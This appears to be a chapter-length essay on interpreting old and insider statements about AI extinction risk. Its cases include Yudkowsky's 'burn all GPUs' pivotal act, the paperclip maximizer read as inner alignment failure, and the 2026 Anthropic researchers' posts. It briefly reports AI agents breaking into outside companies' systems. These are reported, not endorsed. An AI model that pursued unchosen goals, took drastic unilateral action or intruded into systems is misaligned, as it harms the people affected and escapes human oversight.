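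Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, lists reasons why he expected AGI to kill everyone. The sixth is that one careful group building a safe AI wouldn't be enough, because somebody else would build a dangerous one within months or a few years. The careful group would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. He writes, "The example I usually give is 'burn all GPUs'". GPUs are the chips that companies use to train and run AI.

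He immediately adds that he doesn't think anyone should actually do this with a powerful AGI. Tiny machines would have to hunt down every GPU in a complicated world, and making an AI do that safely would be needlessly hard. He also expected all the pivotal acts he knew of to stay outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people will discuss as respectable, so he picked an example that he could disown. If somebody asked how he dared to propose burning all GPUs, he could reply that he didn't advocate it and that it was only "a mild overestimate" of how powerful the real act would have to be.

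So Yudkowsky expected people to report the example as his plan, and answered them in advance. But the disclaimer appears only once, and he keeps using the example. In the seventh item he says that burning all GPUs "would actually stop" a rival laboratory from destroying the world. In the eleventh he writes, "You don’t get 1000 failed tries at burning all GPUs—because people will notice". He means that an AI can't learn such a task by trial and error, but quoted alone, the line sounds like advice to people plotting to burn GPUs.

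His denial deserves some weight, even though a suspicious reader might dismiss it because he admitted choosing an example he could disown. He gave a technical reason for rejecting the idea, and he conceded that if no smaller act would be enough, burning the GPUs would be the correct answer and he couldn't deny supporting it. That concession makes the denial more believable, because someone who only wanted to protect himself would have left it out, but it also shows how little he was denying.

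A writer who uses an example as a stand-in is still committed to the claim it represents. An engineer who says that a bridge must carry forty elephants has no plans for elephants, but can't then claim that it only needs to carry bicycles. Yudkowsky is likewise committed to the view that survival requires an act almost as powerful as destroying the world's AI chips. He confirms this in the seventh item, where he writes that no weak pivotal act exists. He is also committed to the view that at least one act most people would find unacceptable might be justified, although he doesn't name it. A critic who objects to a small group using AI to do something drastic to everyone else is therefore arguing with a view Yudkowsky held.

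Yudkowsky was explaining why he expected people to fail, so his example would not be a plan even with a milder act in place of the burning. He thought people would need to achieve a pivotal act but were not on course to build any AI that could do it safely. In 2023 he did publicly call for a halt to large training runs, which governments would enforce by restricting and tracking GPUs. That proposal differs from the 2022 example because governments, not an AI, would act, and they would do so to stop anyone from building the kind of AI that would carry out the burning.

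### The paperclip maximizer

The earliest known texts of the paperclip thought experiment are from 2003, and in the passages that mention paperclips, nobody asks for them. In the popular version, a factory owner tells a superintelligent AI to make paperclips, and it obeys so thoroughly that it turns the whole planet into them. The lesson of that version is to be careful what you ask for.

On 11 March 2003 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that hostile AIs would disturb him less if he expected them to have any of certain qualities besides "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". In the same discussion he gave AIXI-tl, a theoretical design by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, as an example of a system that would be superhumanly effective, permanently hostile and not sentient. He seems to have been illustrating how empty such a mind could be.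 He didn't explain where its goal would come from.

Bostrom used the example in a paper he presented at a conference in Germany that summer. He wrote that a superintelligence could have "something completely arbitrary" as its only goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. He later added that this might happen if well-meaning programmers "make a big mistake in designing its goal system". The programmers create a paperclip maximizer by accident, so even this version differs from the story about the factory owner.

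People who work on AI safety now distinguish two readings of the paperclip maximizer. In one, called outer alignment failure, humans give the AI a badly chosen goal and it pursues that goal faithfully. In the other, called inner alignment failure, humans intend some other goal, but the AI's internal processes settle on one that nobody chose and that looks arbitrary to humans. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky has since said that he meant the second. In a 2018 tweet, he described a goal that would seem "randomly-rolled" to us and that tiny molecular shapes resembling paperclips would happen to satisfy most efficiently. The entry now calls the AI a "squiggle maximizer" to avoid suggesting that a company asked for what it makes.

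The wiki's editors have changed their account of where the idea came from. LessWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer*, an older version of the entry, credits Bostrom's 2003 paper and draws a broader lesson, that an extremely capable AI could have goals completely alien to ours. According to the edit history of LessWrong's *paperclip maximizer*, a later version credited conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and an editor then changed the credit to Yudkowsky's mailing list message. The same revision made a smaller and better change by attributing to Yudkowsky the claim that the intended lesson was inner alignment failure, which the entry had stated as fact.

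The attribution matters because the evidence is his own testimony, given about fifteen years later in terms the field developed in the meantime. The March 2003 message is compatible with what he says, but it doesn't show that he had this lesson in mind. He believes he wrote an earlier, fuller message, and in 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it. Nobody seems to have found one, but this is only weak evidence against him because the old archives have gaps.

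Consider an invented forum comment from 2008, "If we build it this decade, we'll get a paperclipper." Someone who knows only the popular version of the paperclip thought experiment will think the writer expected an AI to take a careless request too literally. They may add that the writer was wrong, because today's language models understand what people mean by such a request. But the writer may have meant that the builders wouldn't know how to give the AI any particular goal. Such an AI could understand exactly what people wanted and still pursue something else. The success of language models at following instructions would then count much less against the prediction.

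A historian can't tell from the comment alone which of these its author meant, and some regulars used "paperclipper" for any AI with worthless goals. The historian should look for the solution the writer recommended. Someone who wanted clearer instructions probably meant the first, and someone who wanted a better understanding of how an AI's goals form probably meant the second.

### Ordinary words with special meanings

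Terms made of ordinary words cause more trouble than terms that sound like jargon, such as "paperclipper," because readers don't notice that they need to look up the ordinary ones.

"Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's term for AI that reliably preserves what humans value. As RationalWiki points out, it doesn't mean obedient AI. "Unfriendly AI" is more misleading because it sounds hostile, but the term can also apply to an AI that is indifferent to people, or simply one that nobody has proved Friendly. Someone who warned in a 2005 message that a company was about to build an unfriendly AI wasn't necessarily accusing anyone of malice.

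The word "Friendly" also confused the argument about Roko's basilisk. RationalWiki stresses that the AI in Roko's argument is the Friendly one, "the one we get if everything goes right". To Yudkowsky this was close to a contradiction, because torture and blackmail go against the human values that a Friendly AI would preserve by definition. When he wrote that the probability of a Friendly AI torturing people who hadn't helped it was about zero, he was partly making a claim about what the word means. He was not saying that every superintelligence would be harmless.

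In *AGI Ruin*, a "pivotal act" is a single, very large act that stops other people from building an AI that destroys the world. Yudkowsky mocks the idea of setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to improve public debate, which he says would be "cool" but wouldn't stop anybody. An outsider could take the term to mean any important step, such as a new law or an influential report. That reader could misunderstand a writer who says that no laboratory is planning a pivotal act, since the writer may still think that laboratories do plenty of important work. The reader would also badly underestimate how radical it is to say that we need one.

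"Alignment" can mislead in the opposite direction, by making a modest standard sound demanding. At the start of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that if an AGI could carry out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, "I'll take it". He is rejecting many readers' assumption that he calls alignment so difficult because he wants an AI with perfect values or a mathematical proof of safety. Elsewhere the word often means that a chatbot is helpful and follows its developer's rules. A company can therefore honestly report good progress on alignment in the same month that Yudkowsky honestly says there has been almost none.

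Like "doom" in p(doom), these words have several meanings even among insiders, so a glossary is only a first step. A definition by the same author from about the same time is safer. Yudkowsky gave one for "alignment", and said that anyone who thought he was asking for more had "failed at reading comprehension". He also warned that the list was for people who already knew terms such as "orthogonality" (the idea that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal), and that everyone else needed a different introduction.

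### "Epistemic status"

Some writers try to prevent misreadings by opening with an "epistemic status", the note that the EA Forum encourages. An EA Forum post about quantum immortality, the idea that a person always survives in some branch of a quantum universe, has a fairly informative one. It says that the post presents a thought experiment by James Miller and Alexey Turchin's "musings on possible solutions", that both men accept "high chances" of quantum immortality, and that some of the later ideas are more personal to Turchin.

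The label gives a historian reason not to treat every idea in the post as a belief the two men share. It also shows that they aren't just supposing the central premise but think it has a good chance of being true, though "high chances" could mean 40% or 90%. A historian also can't tell from the label whether they accept what seems to follow from the premise. In the summary below it, the writer asks whether someone who is sure to survive can bet that p(doom) is small. If a quotation left out the question mark and the "if" at the start of the summary, readers would mistake the question for a forecast.

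Labels such as "speculative" don't correspond to fixed levels of confidence, because authors use them differently. One author might apply the word to a claim he thinks is 80% likely, out of modesty or to discourage angry replies, while another uses it for an idea she has barely considered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of people who believe an alarming idea would call their post speculative, compared with 60% of those who are only exploring it. The label would then halve the odds that the author believes the idea, lowering the probability from 50% to 33% if belief and exploration were equally likely beforehand. That is a real change, but it is far from proof that the author didn't believe the idea.

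A label usually covers a whole post, although an author may be certain of one paragraph and guessing in the next. Many labels don't mention confidence. Some describe how long the author spent on the post or what they know about the subject, which is more useful for deciding whether to trust the claims than for deciding whether the author believed them. Yudkowsky opens *AGI Ruin* by calling it a "poorly organized list of individual rants", which serves much the same purpose as a label. He was apologizing for the order of the items, but a reader could easily take this as an admission that he wasn't sure.

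An author can also add or change a label after readers complain, so a historian should check an archived copy before treating the label as a record of what the author thought when writing the post. And people who copy a sentence from the post can easily leave out the label, as they can with the warning on PauseAI's list. Authors who want a qualification to be quoted along with a claim should put both in the same sentence.

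## Cases of old or insider statements quoted to a new audience

An author who qualifies a claim in the same sentence still can't choose who will read it or when. Alice Marwick and danah boyd popularized the term "context collapse" with a 2011 article on how Twitter users imagine their readers. Many of the users they asked said they wrote for friends or for themselves, although employers, relatives and strangers could read the same posts. In 2018 Petter Bae Brandtzaeg and Marika Lüders proposed the related idea of "time collapse". Social media keep old posts next to new ones, so a post written years ago can reach readers as if it were current.

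A blog post from 2015 is good evidence of what its author believed in 2015. How strongly it suggests that the author still believes it depends on how long people tend to keep such views. If people had a 5% chance each year of abandoning such a view (an invented figure), someone who held it in 2015 would have about a 57% chance of still holding it in 2026 (0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57). A sincere restatement in 2025 would raise that to 95%. Critics also use old statements as evidence of an author's habits of judgement, such as overconfidence. A retraction matters less for that purpose, because an author can change their mind about a claim and keep the habit that led to it.

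### Altman's blog post in the Senate

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee that was considering rules for AI. A rush transcript of the hearing is in Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said in his opening remarks that perhaps the biggest nightmare was the loss of huge numbers of jobs. He later quoted Altman as having called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman "may have had in mind" the effect on jobs, and asked him what his biggest nightmare was and whether he shared the concern.

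Altman answered the part about jobs. He expected GPT-4 to automate some jobs entirely and create better ones, and advised the senators to think of it as "a tool, not a creature". Two witnesses later, Gary Marcus said he didn't think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal invited Altman to respond, and Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many ways but didn't mention extinction.

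The quotation came from Altman's (2015) blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which is about extinction and never mentions jobs. In the sentence after the one Blumenthal read out, Altman wrote that an engineered virus was more certain to happen than superhuman machines but unlikely to "destroy every human in the universe". He continued that a machine wouldn't have to be evil to wipe people out, because it could do so while pursuing some other goal, much as people wash their hands to get rid of bacteria. He also wrote that surviving such machines "may not be possible."

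Blumenthal quoted the words accurately, but one more sentence from the post would have ruled out his interpretation. He may have seen only the sentence he quoted, perhaps in a briefing. The full post was circulating at the time. Jimenez (2023) had copied it and its sequel to LessWrong 18 days before the hearing, in *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, and was surprised that more people hadn't read them. But nobody needs to have misled Blumenthal, since he was already worried about jobs and read that worry into the sentence.

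Altman's first answer implied, on Grice's account of conversation, that he accepted Blumenthal's interpretation, because a cooperative speaker would normally correct such a large mistake. But the answer is weak evidence that he did accept it, since Blumenthal had asked two questions at once and the head of an AI company has little to gain from telling legislators that his product might end humanity. A historian would conclude that Altman mainly feared unemployment in 2023 if they had only the first answer, or that he was predicting extinction to the Senate if they had only the blog post.

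Better evidence than either of these for what Altman believed that month is the public statement he signed two weeks after the hearing, a single sentence organised by the Center for AI Safety, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He also still supported regulation. The sequel to his 2015 post begins with a section on the need for it, and at the hearing he proposed licensing and testing the most capable models.

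### The Anthropic posts of September 2026

Blumenthal's mistake reached the people in a hearing room and those watching the hearing. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who was resigning from Anthropic, posted a warning on X that drew more than 100 million views within days. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030 or so. He said this was "not a marketing stunt", and that he heard executives and senior researchers express fear in private that they toned down for the press.

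Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that people there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" His own estimate was a probability above 10% within the next decade. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", perhaps in the next few years.

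These posts make different claims. Coxon's period ended with the decade, a little over three years away, while Hubinger's covered ten years. Someone could believe everything Hubinger wrote and still think extinction by 2030 very unlikely. The word "could" does not indicate how likely something is, so the only probability in the exchange is Hubinger's. Axios nevertheless introduced all three researchers as warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade".

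Reporters lost other details when they compared and shortened the posts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, calls the 10% median from the 2022 survey of AI researchers close to Hubinger's figure. But the survey question set no time limit and included outcomes in which people survive but lose power over their future, whereas Hubinger gave ten years and specified the death of all humans. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) reproduces a BBC report, which adds that Hubinger called the risk from existing models "low" and was worried about what they might develop into. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure of the race between them, but he never called it fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling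 with our lives* points out. He also thought private companies shouldn't be deciding alone whether to build such systems.

Insiders had said much the same as Coxon on at least four occasions since 2023, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, yet many people reacted as though his warning were news. Jan Leike's resignation post from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. Part of the explanation may be that by September, AI agents had broken into outside companies' systems and most Americans opposed new data centres near them. Lichtenberg also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people encounter it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so we can't judge from the number of views whether Coxon was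 right or sincere.

#### Gaffe, marketing or belief

Many people called Hubinger's post either a disastrous gaffe or calculated fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Calling it a gaffe implies that Hubinger told the wrong audience what he really thinks, whereas calling it marketing implies that he chose his words for that audience.

Critics suspected that warnings about AI were marketing before the posts appeared. In June 2026 Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* reported that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing". By September the company was weeks away from selling shares to the public. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, explains that investors who pay an enormous price want an enormously powerful technology, and that an AI able to end civilization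 could surely also do office tasks such as answering e-mails. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, describes the extinction story as one the AI industry has imposed.

Two prominent versions of the marketing argument don't accuse the researchers of lying. Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not". Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), calls them "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it, but he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger "really believe all they say in good faith". Both critics argue that the warnings help the industry, which sincere warnings can do as well as cynical ones. Seymour also calls Hubinger's post "officially sanctioned", which is harder to reconcile with its wording. Hubinger gave his number as a personal view and wrote that Anthropic was "not clearly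 on track" to solve the problem. It would be odd for a company to approve that statement just before a share sale.

Coxon's circumstances count against a financial motive. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he says he left before any of his equity vested and has nothing to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. He could still have had other motives. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* notes that he gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before posting and was considering a career in independent commentary. In his newsletter, Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says he thinks Coxon probably also asked advocacy groups to amplify the post, but he calls this normal practice and considers Coxon sincere. People who believe a warning also want to publicise it, so the preparation is poor evidence for or against Coxon's sincerity. It does show that he meant to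 reach outsiders, whereas Hubinger was replying to a former colleague, so context collapse explains more of what happened to Hubinger's post than to Coxon's.

Others took the posts as plain statements of belief and were horrified. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, traces the belief to a Silicon Valley ideology of salvation through technology. His title presents a forecast as a threat, which in Searle's terms is a different speech act. A threat requires an intention to do the thing, and Hubinger was describing something he wanted to prevent. Newport's underlying complaint is fairer, since people who keep building something they consider this dangerous do owe the public an explanation. But he also writes that the researchers declared no interest in stopping, when Coxon had just stopped and had urged others in the labs to call for different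 conditions. Newport also suggests that Hubinger meant poorly supervised AI agents like those that had carried out that summer's hacks, but according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Hubinger's concern was superintelligence.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026), the psychiatrist who started Slate Star Codex, uses old statements to argue that AI company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took part in a long discussion of AI risk strategy with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. This is a sensible use of an old text, because Amodei can't have been trying to raise 2026 share prices in 2013, so he is very unlikely to have invented the concern as advertising. Alexander's quotations from a 2017 podcast are weaker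 evidence. Amodei says there that he mainly works on safety and hopes AI organisations will cooperate, which someone with a fairly low p(doom) could also say. None of the early statements can show why a company chooses to repeat its warnings in a particular month.

#### What outsiders heard in "10%"

Even readers who accepted that Hubinger was sincere could misunderstand his number. Axios describes AI researchers as speaking a "probabilistic dialect", in which a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for great uncertainty about a new technology. People outside the labs hear it as a safety finding, as if Boeing's head of safety had announced a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft.

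In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) argues that when the public hears "10%" from someone whose title is alignment science lead, it assumes an expert has calculated the figure from evidence. Gold says the number is a subjective credence based mostly on judgement, because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI or has a record of predicting one. He would like researchers to describe the danger without a number.

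Gold's description makes the post more useful to a historian, because a subjective credence is what someone studying Hubinger's beliefs wants to find. Hubinger labelled this one as personal and specified the event and period it covered. The statement was clearer than most on PauseAI's list. Gold's advice would spare outsiders a false impression of precision, but they would be told only that "AI could kill all humans", which is consistent with a credence of 0.001 as well as 0.5.

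"We" is harder to interpret than the number. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks all described what other people in their industry believe. They were well placed to know, and Marks added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. But people at work hear most from the colleagues who agree with them, and all three worked at Anthropic, which has always presented itself as the company most concerned about safety. Lambert thinks that many employees of the leading labs share Coxon's views but isn't sure they are a majority. Roughly 1,400 such employees signed a letter from July 2026, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, but their signatures don't show how many share Coxon's views. The letter asked for tools to slow AI development, which people might want because they fear cyberattacks or lost jobs.

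### Executives' warnings as evidence in a lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits filed a complaint in San Francisco against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* asks a court to restrain the companies under California law, and draws much of its introduction from the companies' own warnings. The plaintiffs reject the theory that these warnings are marketing, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

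The quotations span twelve years, but a reader who skips the footnotes would not know it:

| Speaker | Statement quoted or described | Year | Where the complaint gives the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | Building AI is "summoning the demon" | 2014 | Footnote |
| Altman | AI will "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" | 2015 | Main text |
| Altman | "Probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | 2015 | Footnote, and implied in the text |
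| Altman | He "prep[s] for survival" | 2016 | Footnote |
| Musk | AI could bring "civilization destruction" | 2023 | Footnote |
| Amodei | AI could enable a large-scale biological attack | 2023 | Footnote |
| Amodei | A 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | 2025 | Main text, as "last year" |
| Anthropic | An AI catastrophe might be too large for insurers to cover | 2026 | Main text, as "this week" |

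The plaintiffs quote the 2015 blog post more faithfully than Blumenthal did. They present it as a statement about humanity's survival, and their ellipsis removes only an abbreviation and a footnote mark. They also call Altman OpenAI's "now-CEO", so readers can tell that he wrote the post before he ran the company, which didn't exist until that December.

Altman's remark about the end of the world needs more care because it sounds much more like a joke than an announcement. He made it at a technology conference, and it continued, "in the meantime, there will be great companies created". The plaintiffs include this second half but introduce the remark with the verb "announced". The best way to check a joke is to compare it with what the speaker said in earnest at about the same time. The blog post confirms that Altman took the danger seriously, but it doesn't confirm that he thought it probable.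 The greatest threat people face can still be unlikely, and in the post he thought an engineered virus more certain. A reader who took the conference remark literally would conclude that he put the probability above 0.5, which the post doesn't support.

The quotation about survival has lost more of its context. According to the complaint, Altman prepares for disaster because AI might attack people. In the New Yorker profile, the source of the quotation, he first mentions a lethal synthetic virus, then lists AI that attacks us and nations fighting with nuclear weapons over scarce resources. He introduces all of these as things his friends talk about when they get drunk. Every quoted word is genuine, as in the advertisement for *Seven*, but the plaintiffs present one item on his list as his only reason for preparing.

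Amodei's entry joins two statements. The plaintiffs give his 25% estimate from September 2025, then write that "this threat, according to Amodei, includes" a large-scale biological attack, and cite a news report from July 2023. He may well have had biological attacks in mind both times, but he didn't say the earlier warning explained the later number. Skinner uses the term "mythology of doctrines" for historians' habit of assembling a theory from scattered remarks in this way. The 25% is also not a probability of extinction, since things can go really, really badly without killing everyone.

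The sentence about insurers comes from a document that Anthropic had to file before selling shares. Lawyers write such documents to disclose risks, including remote ones, partly so that investors can't later say they weren't warned. The sentence is therefore good evidence that the company officially recognises that a catastrophe is possible, but poor evidence of how likely anyone there thinks one is.

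These faults matter less for the plaintiffs' main aim, which is to show that the companies knew about the danger. An old statement can be better evidence of that than a new one because it shows how long an executive has known, and Altman certainly had extinction in mind in 2015. The faults matter more for the plaintiffs' claim that the companies "assign terrifying and intolerably high odds" to devastation, including the death of every human being, because that claim is about the odds they assign now. Of the statements in the table, only Amodei's includes a number, and it is for a vaguer event. Hubinger's post would support the claim about odds much better, though he gave his figure as his own and not as Anthropic's.

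### Garfinkel on Yudkowsky's track record

Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, used Yudkowsky's old writing to judge how far people should trust him. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) argues that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates of the risk more weight than those of any other smart person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel wrote most of the post after Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity" had alarmed readers. He gives several examples of what he regards as dramatic and overconfident predictions, and the main ones date from 1999 to 2008.

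In an essay last updated in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought its deliberate misuse was virtually certain and could destroy the planet, so he wanted superintelligence to arrive first. In 2001 he apparently expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Garfinkel counts both predictions as clear failures.

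The third example comes from the 2008 debate with Hanson. Yudkowsky described imagining "a brain in a box in a basement", where a small team has a few deep insights and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. Garfinkel thinks recent AI fits Hanson's side better because it relies on huge amounts of computing power and data. He classes this example as disputable, since nobody could yet say in 2022 that the prediction had failed.

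Garfinkel's text also shows how a summary can exaggerate. He writes that Yudkowsky thought economic output could plausibly rise by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. Hanson had supplied that figure, and a footnote quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the rate "doesn't sound right" except for the final stage, after the AI has nanotechnology. He expected bringing the AI to a critical point to take some number of years first. Garfinkel is right that the forecast is still extreme after this correction, but a reader who skipped the footnote would attribute to Yudkowsky a figure he had mostly rejected.

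Garfinkel calls his examples "cherry-picked" in their heading and writes that a full survey would surely make Yudkowsky look better. He admits that he hasn't properly read some of the works he discusses, isn't sure who wrote one of them, and thinks there is about a 50% chance he will want to correct something. He thinks cherry-picking is normally bad but hopes it is fair when used against someone who is already highly respected and often points to his own successes.

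Admitting to the selection doesn't undo its effect. Someone who makes 20 independent predictions, each with well-judged 90% confidence, has about a 61% chance of getting at least two wrong. Two failures from a long career are therefore compatible with excellent judgement, and readers can't tell how unusual they are without knowing how many predictions Garfinkel passed over. But according to Garfinkel, the fear of nanotechnology was a substantial part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, and a person's main commitments are better evidence of their judgement than a random sample of their comments would be.

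#### Is it fair to count what he wrote at 20?

Garfinkel concedes that it might not be. He still counts the 1999 essay because in it, as later with AI, Yudkowsky gave an unusually high probability to imminent doom from a new technology. Yudkowsky had also thought hard about the subject and was already active among people who discussed it, and it isn't clear when he dropped the belief. Nor does Garfinkel consider 20 very young. He knows many people in their early twenties and expects their current styles of thought to predict their later ones, even as their work improves.

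This argument reasonably treats the essay as evidence of Yudkowsky's habits of judgement. The essay would be terrible evidence of his current views on nanotechnology, because he had disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel replies that the disavowal concerned Yudkowsky's failure to see how hard it is to make AI safe, and that Yudkowsky never publicly acknowledged having been overconfident about dates. If so, the habit could have survived the change of opinion. Still, the evidence must weaken with age. A mistake made at 20 is some evidence about a person of 42, but less than a mistake made at 40 would be, and Garfinkel's most clear-cut examples are also his oldest.

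#### The replies

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, voted against the post. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but argued that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record, and that most people escape such criticism only because they never made big claims. He would correct for the overconfidence and then give Yudkowsky's general outlook considerable weight. Garfinkel replied that an innovative thinker's credences don't necessarily deserve special weight, and that it is important to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon is 5% or 99%.

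Ngo also argued that public records are hard to compare, because some people state their independent impressions and others state their all-things-considered views. Those who state independent impressions will look more extreme and will more often be badly wrong, even if their all-things-considered views are just as sensible. A critic who ranks people by their boldest failed statements will therefore favour those who were quiet or deferential. This is a good objection to such rankings, but it helps Yudkowsky less than it might, because nothing in the quoted passages suggests that he held a milder view after considering what others thought.

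Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought that the exact credences could make an enormous difference. He assumed that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at something like 99.99%. If so, work to prevent a pandemic from ending humanity would matter in only one future out of 10,000, because AI would kill everyone in the others anyway. Shah himself put the chance of doom below 50%, which would reduce the value of the same work by less than half. The 99.99% was only Shah's guess at what Yudkowsky thought. Shah also guessed that Yudkowsky considered his own research a thousand times more valuable than the rest of the field's combined. Ngo accused Shah of being uncharitable in this second guess, because he didn't think Yudkowsky had ever made a claim that big.

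In the discussion, Garfinkel recommended a new post by Paul Christiano that went through specific points of agreement and disagreement with Yudkowsky, and called it more useful overall than his own post. Garfinkel later added a link at the top of his post to his reflections on what it had got right and wrong. Readers who found the list of failed predictions elsewhere would not have seen the recommendation or the link.

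### Old quotations in the TESCREAL argument

Garfinkel was judging one man, but Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the longtermist movement, use old writing to characterise a group of movements. In a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*, they call the group TESCREAL, after transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that the race to build AGI grew out of these movements, and that the movements inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics. Their evidence ranges from Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of Britain's Eugenics Society, to recent statements by people in AI. It includes a racist e-mail that Bostrom sent to the Extropians in 1996.

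Critics object that people who use the acronym "TESCREAL" attribute one person's words to everyone it covers. Ozy Brennan argues in "The 'TESCREAL' Bungle" (*Asterisk*, 2024) that it lumps together people who disagree about a great deal. In 2023, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defend a left-wing version of transhumanism, compared the TESCREAL argument to a conspiracy theory. The objection is strongest when a reader infers one member's present beliefs from another member's old message. Many effective altruists joined the movement long after the Extropians' mailing list had faded and may never have read any of it.

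Gebru and Torres can reasonably reply that much of their argument is about where ideas came from, and old texts are the right evidence for that. They can show that Huxley influenced the people who influenced today's researchers without showing that today's researchers agree with him. They can also point to repetition. A single message from 1996 might be a provocation or a youthful mistake, but if the same person returns to a theme over decades, in edited work as well as on mailing lists, it is probably part of a lasting outlook.

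Later statements support an earlier one only if they make the same claim. Torres has elsewhere pointed to a 2002 article in which Bostrom lists "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that less intelligent people have more children, among the possible threats to humanity's future. In 2014 *Superintelligence* discussed selecting embryos for intelligence. Together these are good evidence of a long-standing interest in using genetics to raise human intelligence, which the comparison with eugenics depends on, but neither repeats what he wrote about race in 1996. Bostrom also ends the 2002 passage by saying that natural human evolution is too slow to have much effect before other developments make the issue moot. Someone who knew only that the threat was on his list would think it worried him more than the passage suggests.

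A person can also reverse one part of an outlook and keep another. In 1999 Yudkowsky wanted superintelligence to arrive as soon as possible, and in 2023 he called for governments to halt the training runs that might produce it. He believed throughout that superintelligence would decide whether humanity survives. A critic can rightly quote the 1999 essay to show that he has long believed this, but it is more than twenty years out of date as evidence that he wants to build superintelligence.

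## Checking a text against bets, conduct, private records and later testimony

Bets, conduct, private records and later testimony come from outside the text and can be better evidence of a writer's beliefs than another essay. A writer who misstates a belief in one public text can misstate it in another, so comparing Yudkowsky's 1999 essay with what he wrote in 2023 may not reveal the misstatement. But people also bet for fun, act inconsistently with their beliefs, vent in their diaries and misremember.

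### How odds bound a credence

A bet makes it costly to state a false belief. Suppose someone stakes $30 to win $70 if an AI passes some test by a certain date. With a credence of p, they expect to win 70p and lose 30(1 − p), so the bet is worth taking only if

70p ≥ 30(1 − p), which means p ≥ 0.30

Whoever takes the other side of the bet should have a credence of at most 0.30. If the first person then refuses to stake $40 to win $60, their credence is probably between 0.30 and 0.40.

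The calculation assumes that the bettors expect to be paid, care only about the money, and value a dollar won as much as a dollar lost. Refusing a bet is weaker evidence than accepting one, because many people dislike gambling or don't want to deal with the paperwork.

### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing about whether AI would become powerful smoothly or in sudden jumps. They looked for a near-term event they disagreed about and found the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students with six very hard problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025. He recorded Yudkowsky's figure as more than 16%.

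Both numbers were recent estimates. Christiano started at 4%, then raised his estimate for gold to 8% after looking at past papers. He kept 4% for solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky doubled a forecast of about 8% that he had seen on a prediction website. He wrote "at least 16%" and said he would have to think more before saying how much higher he would go.

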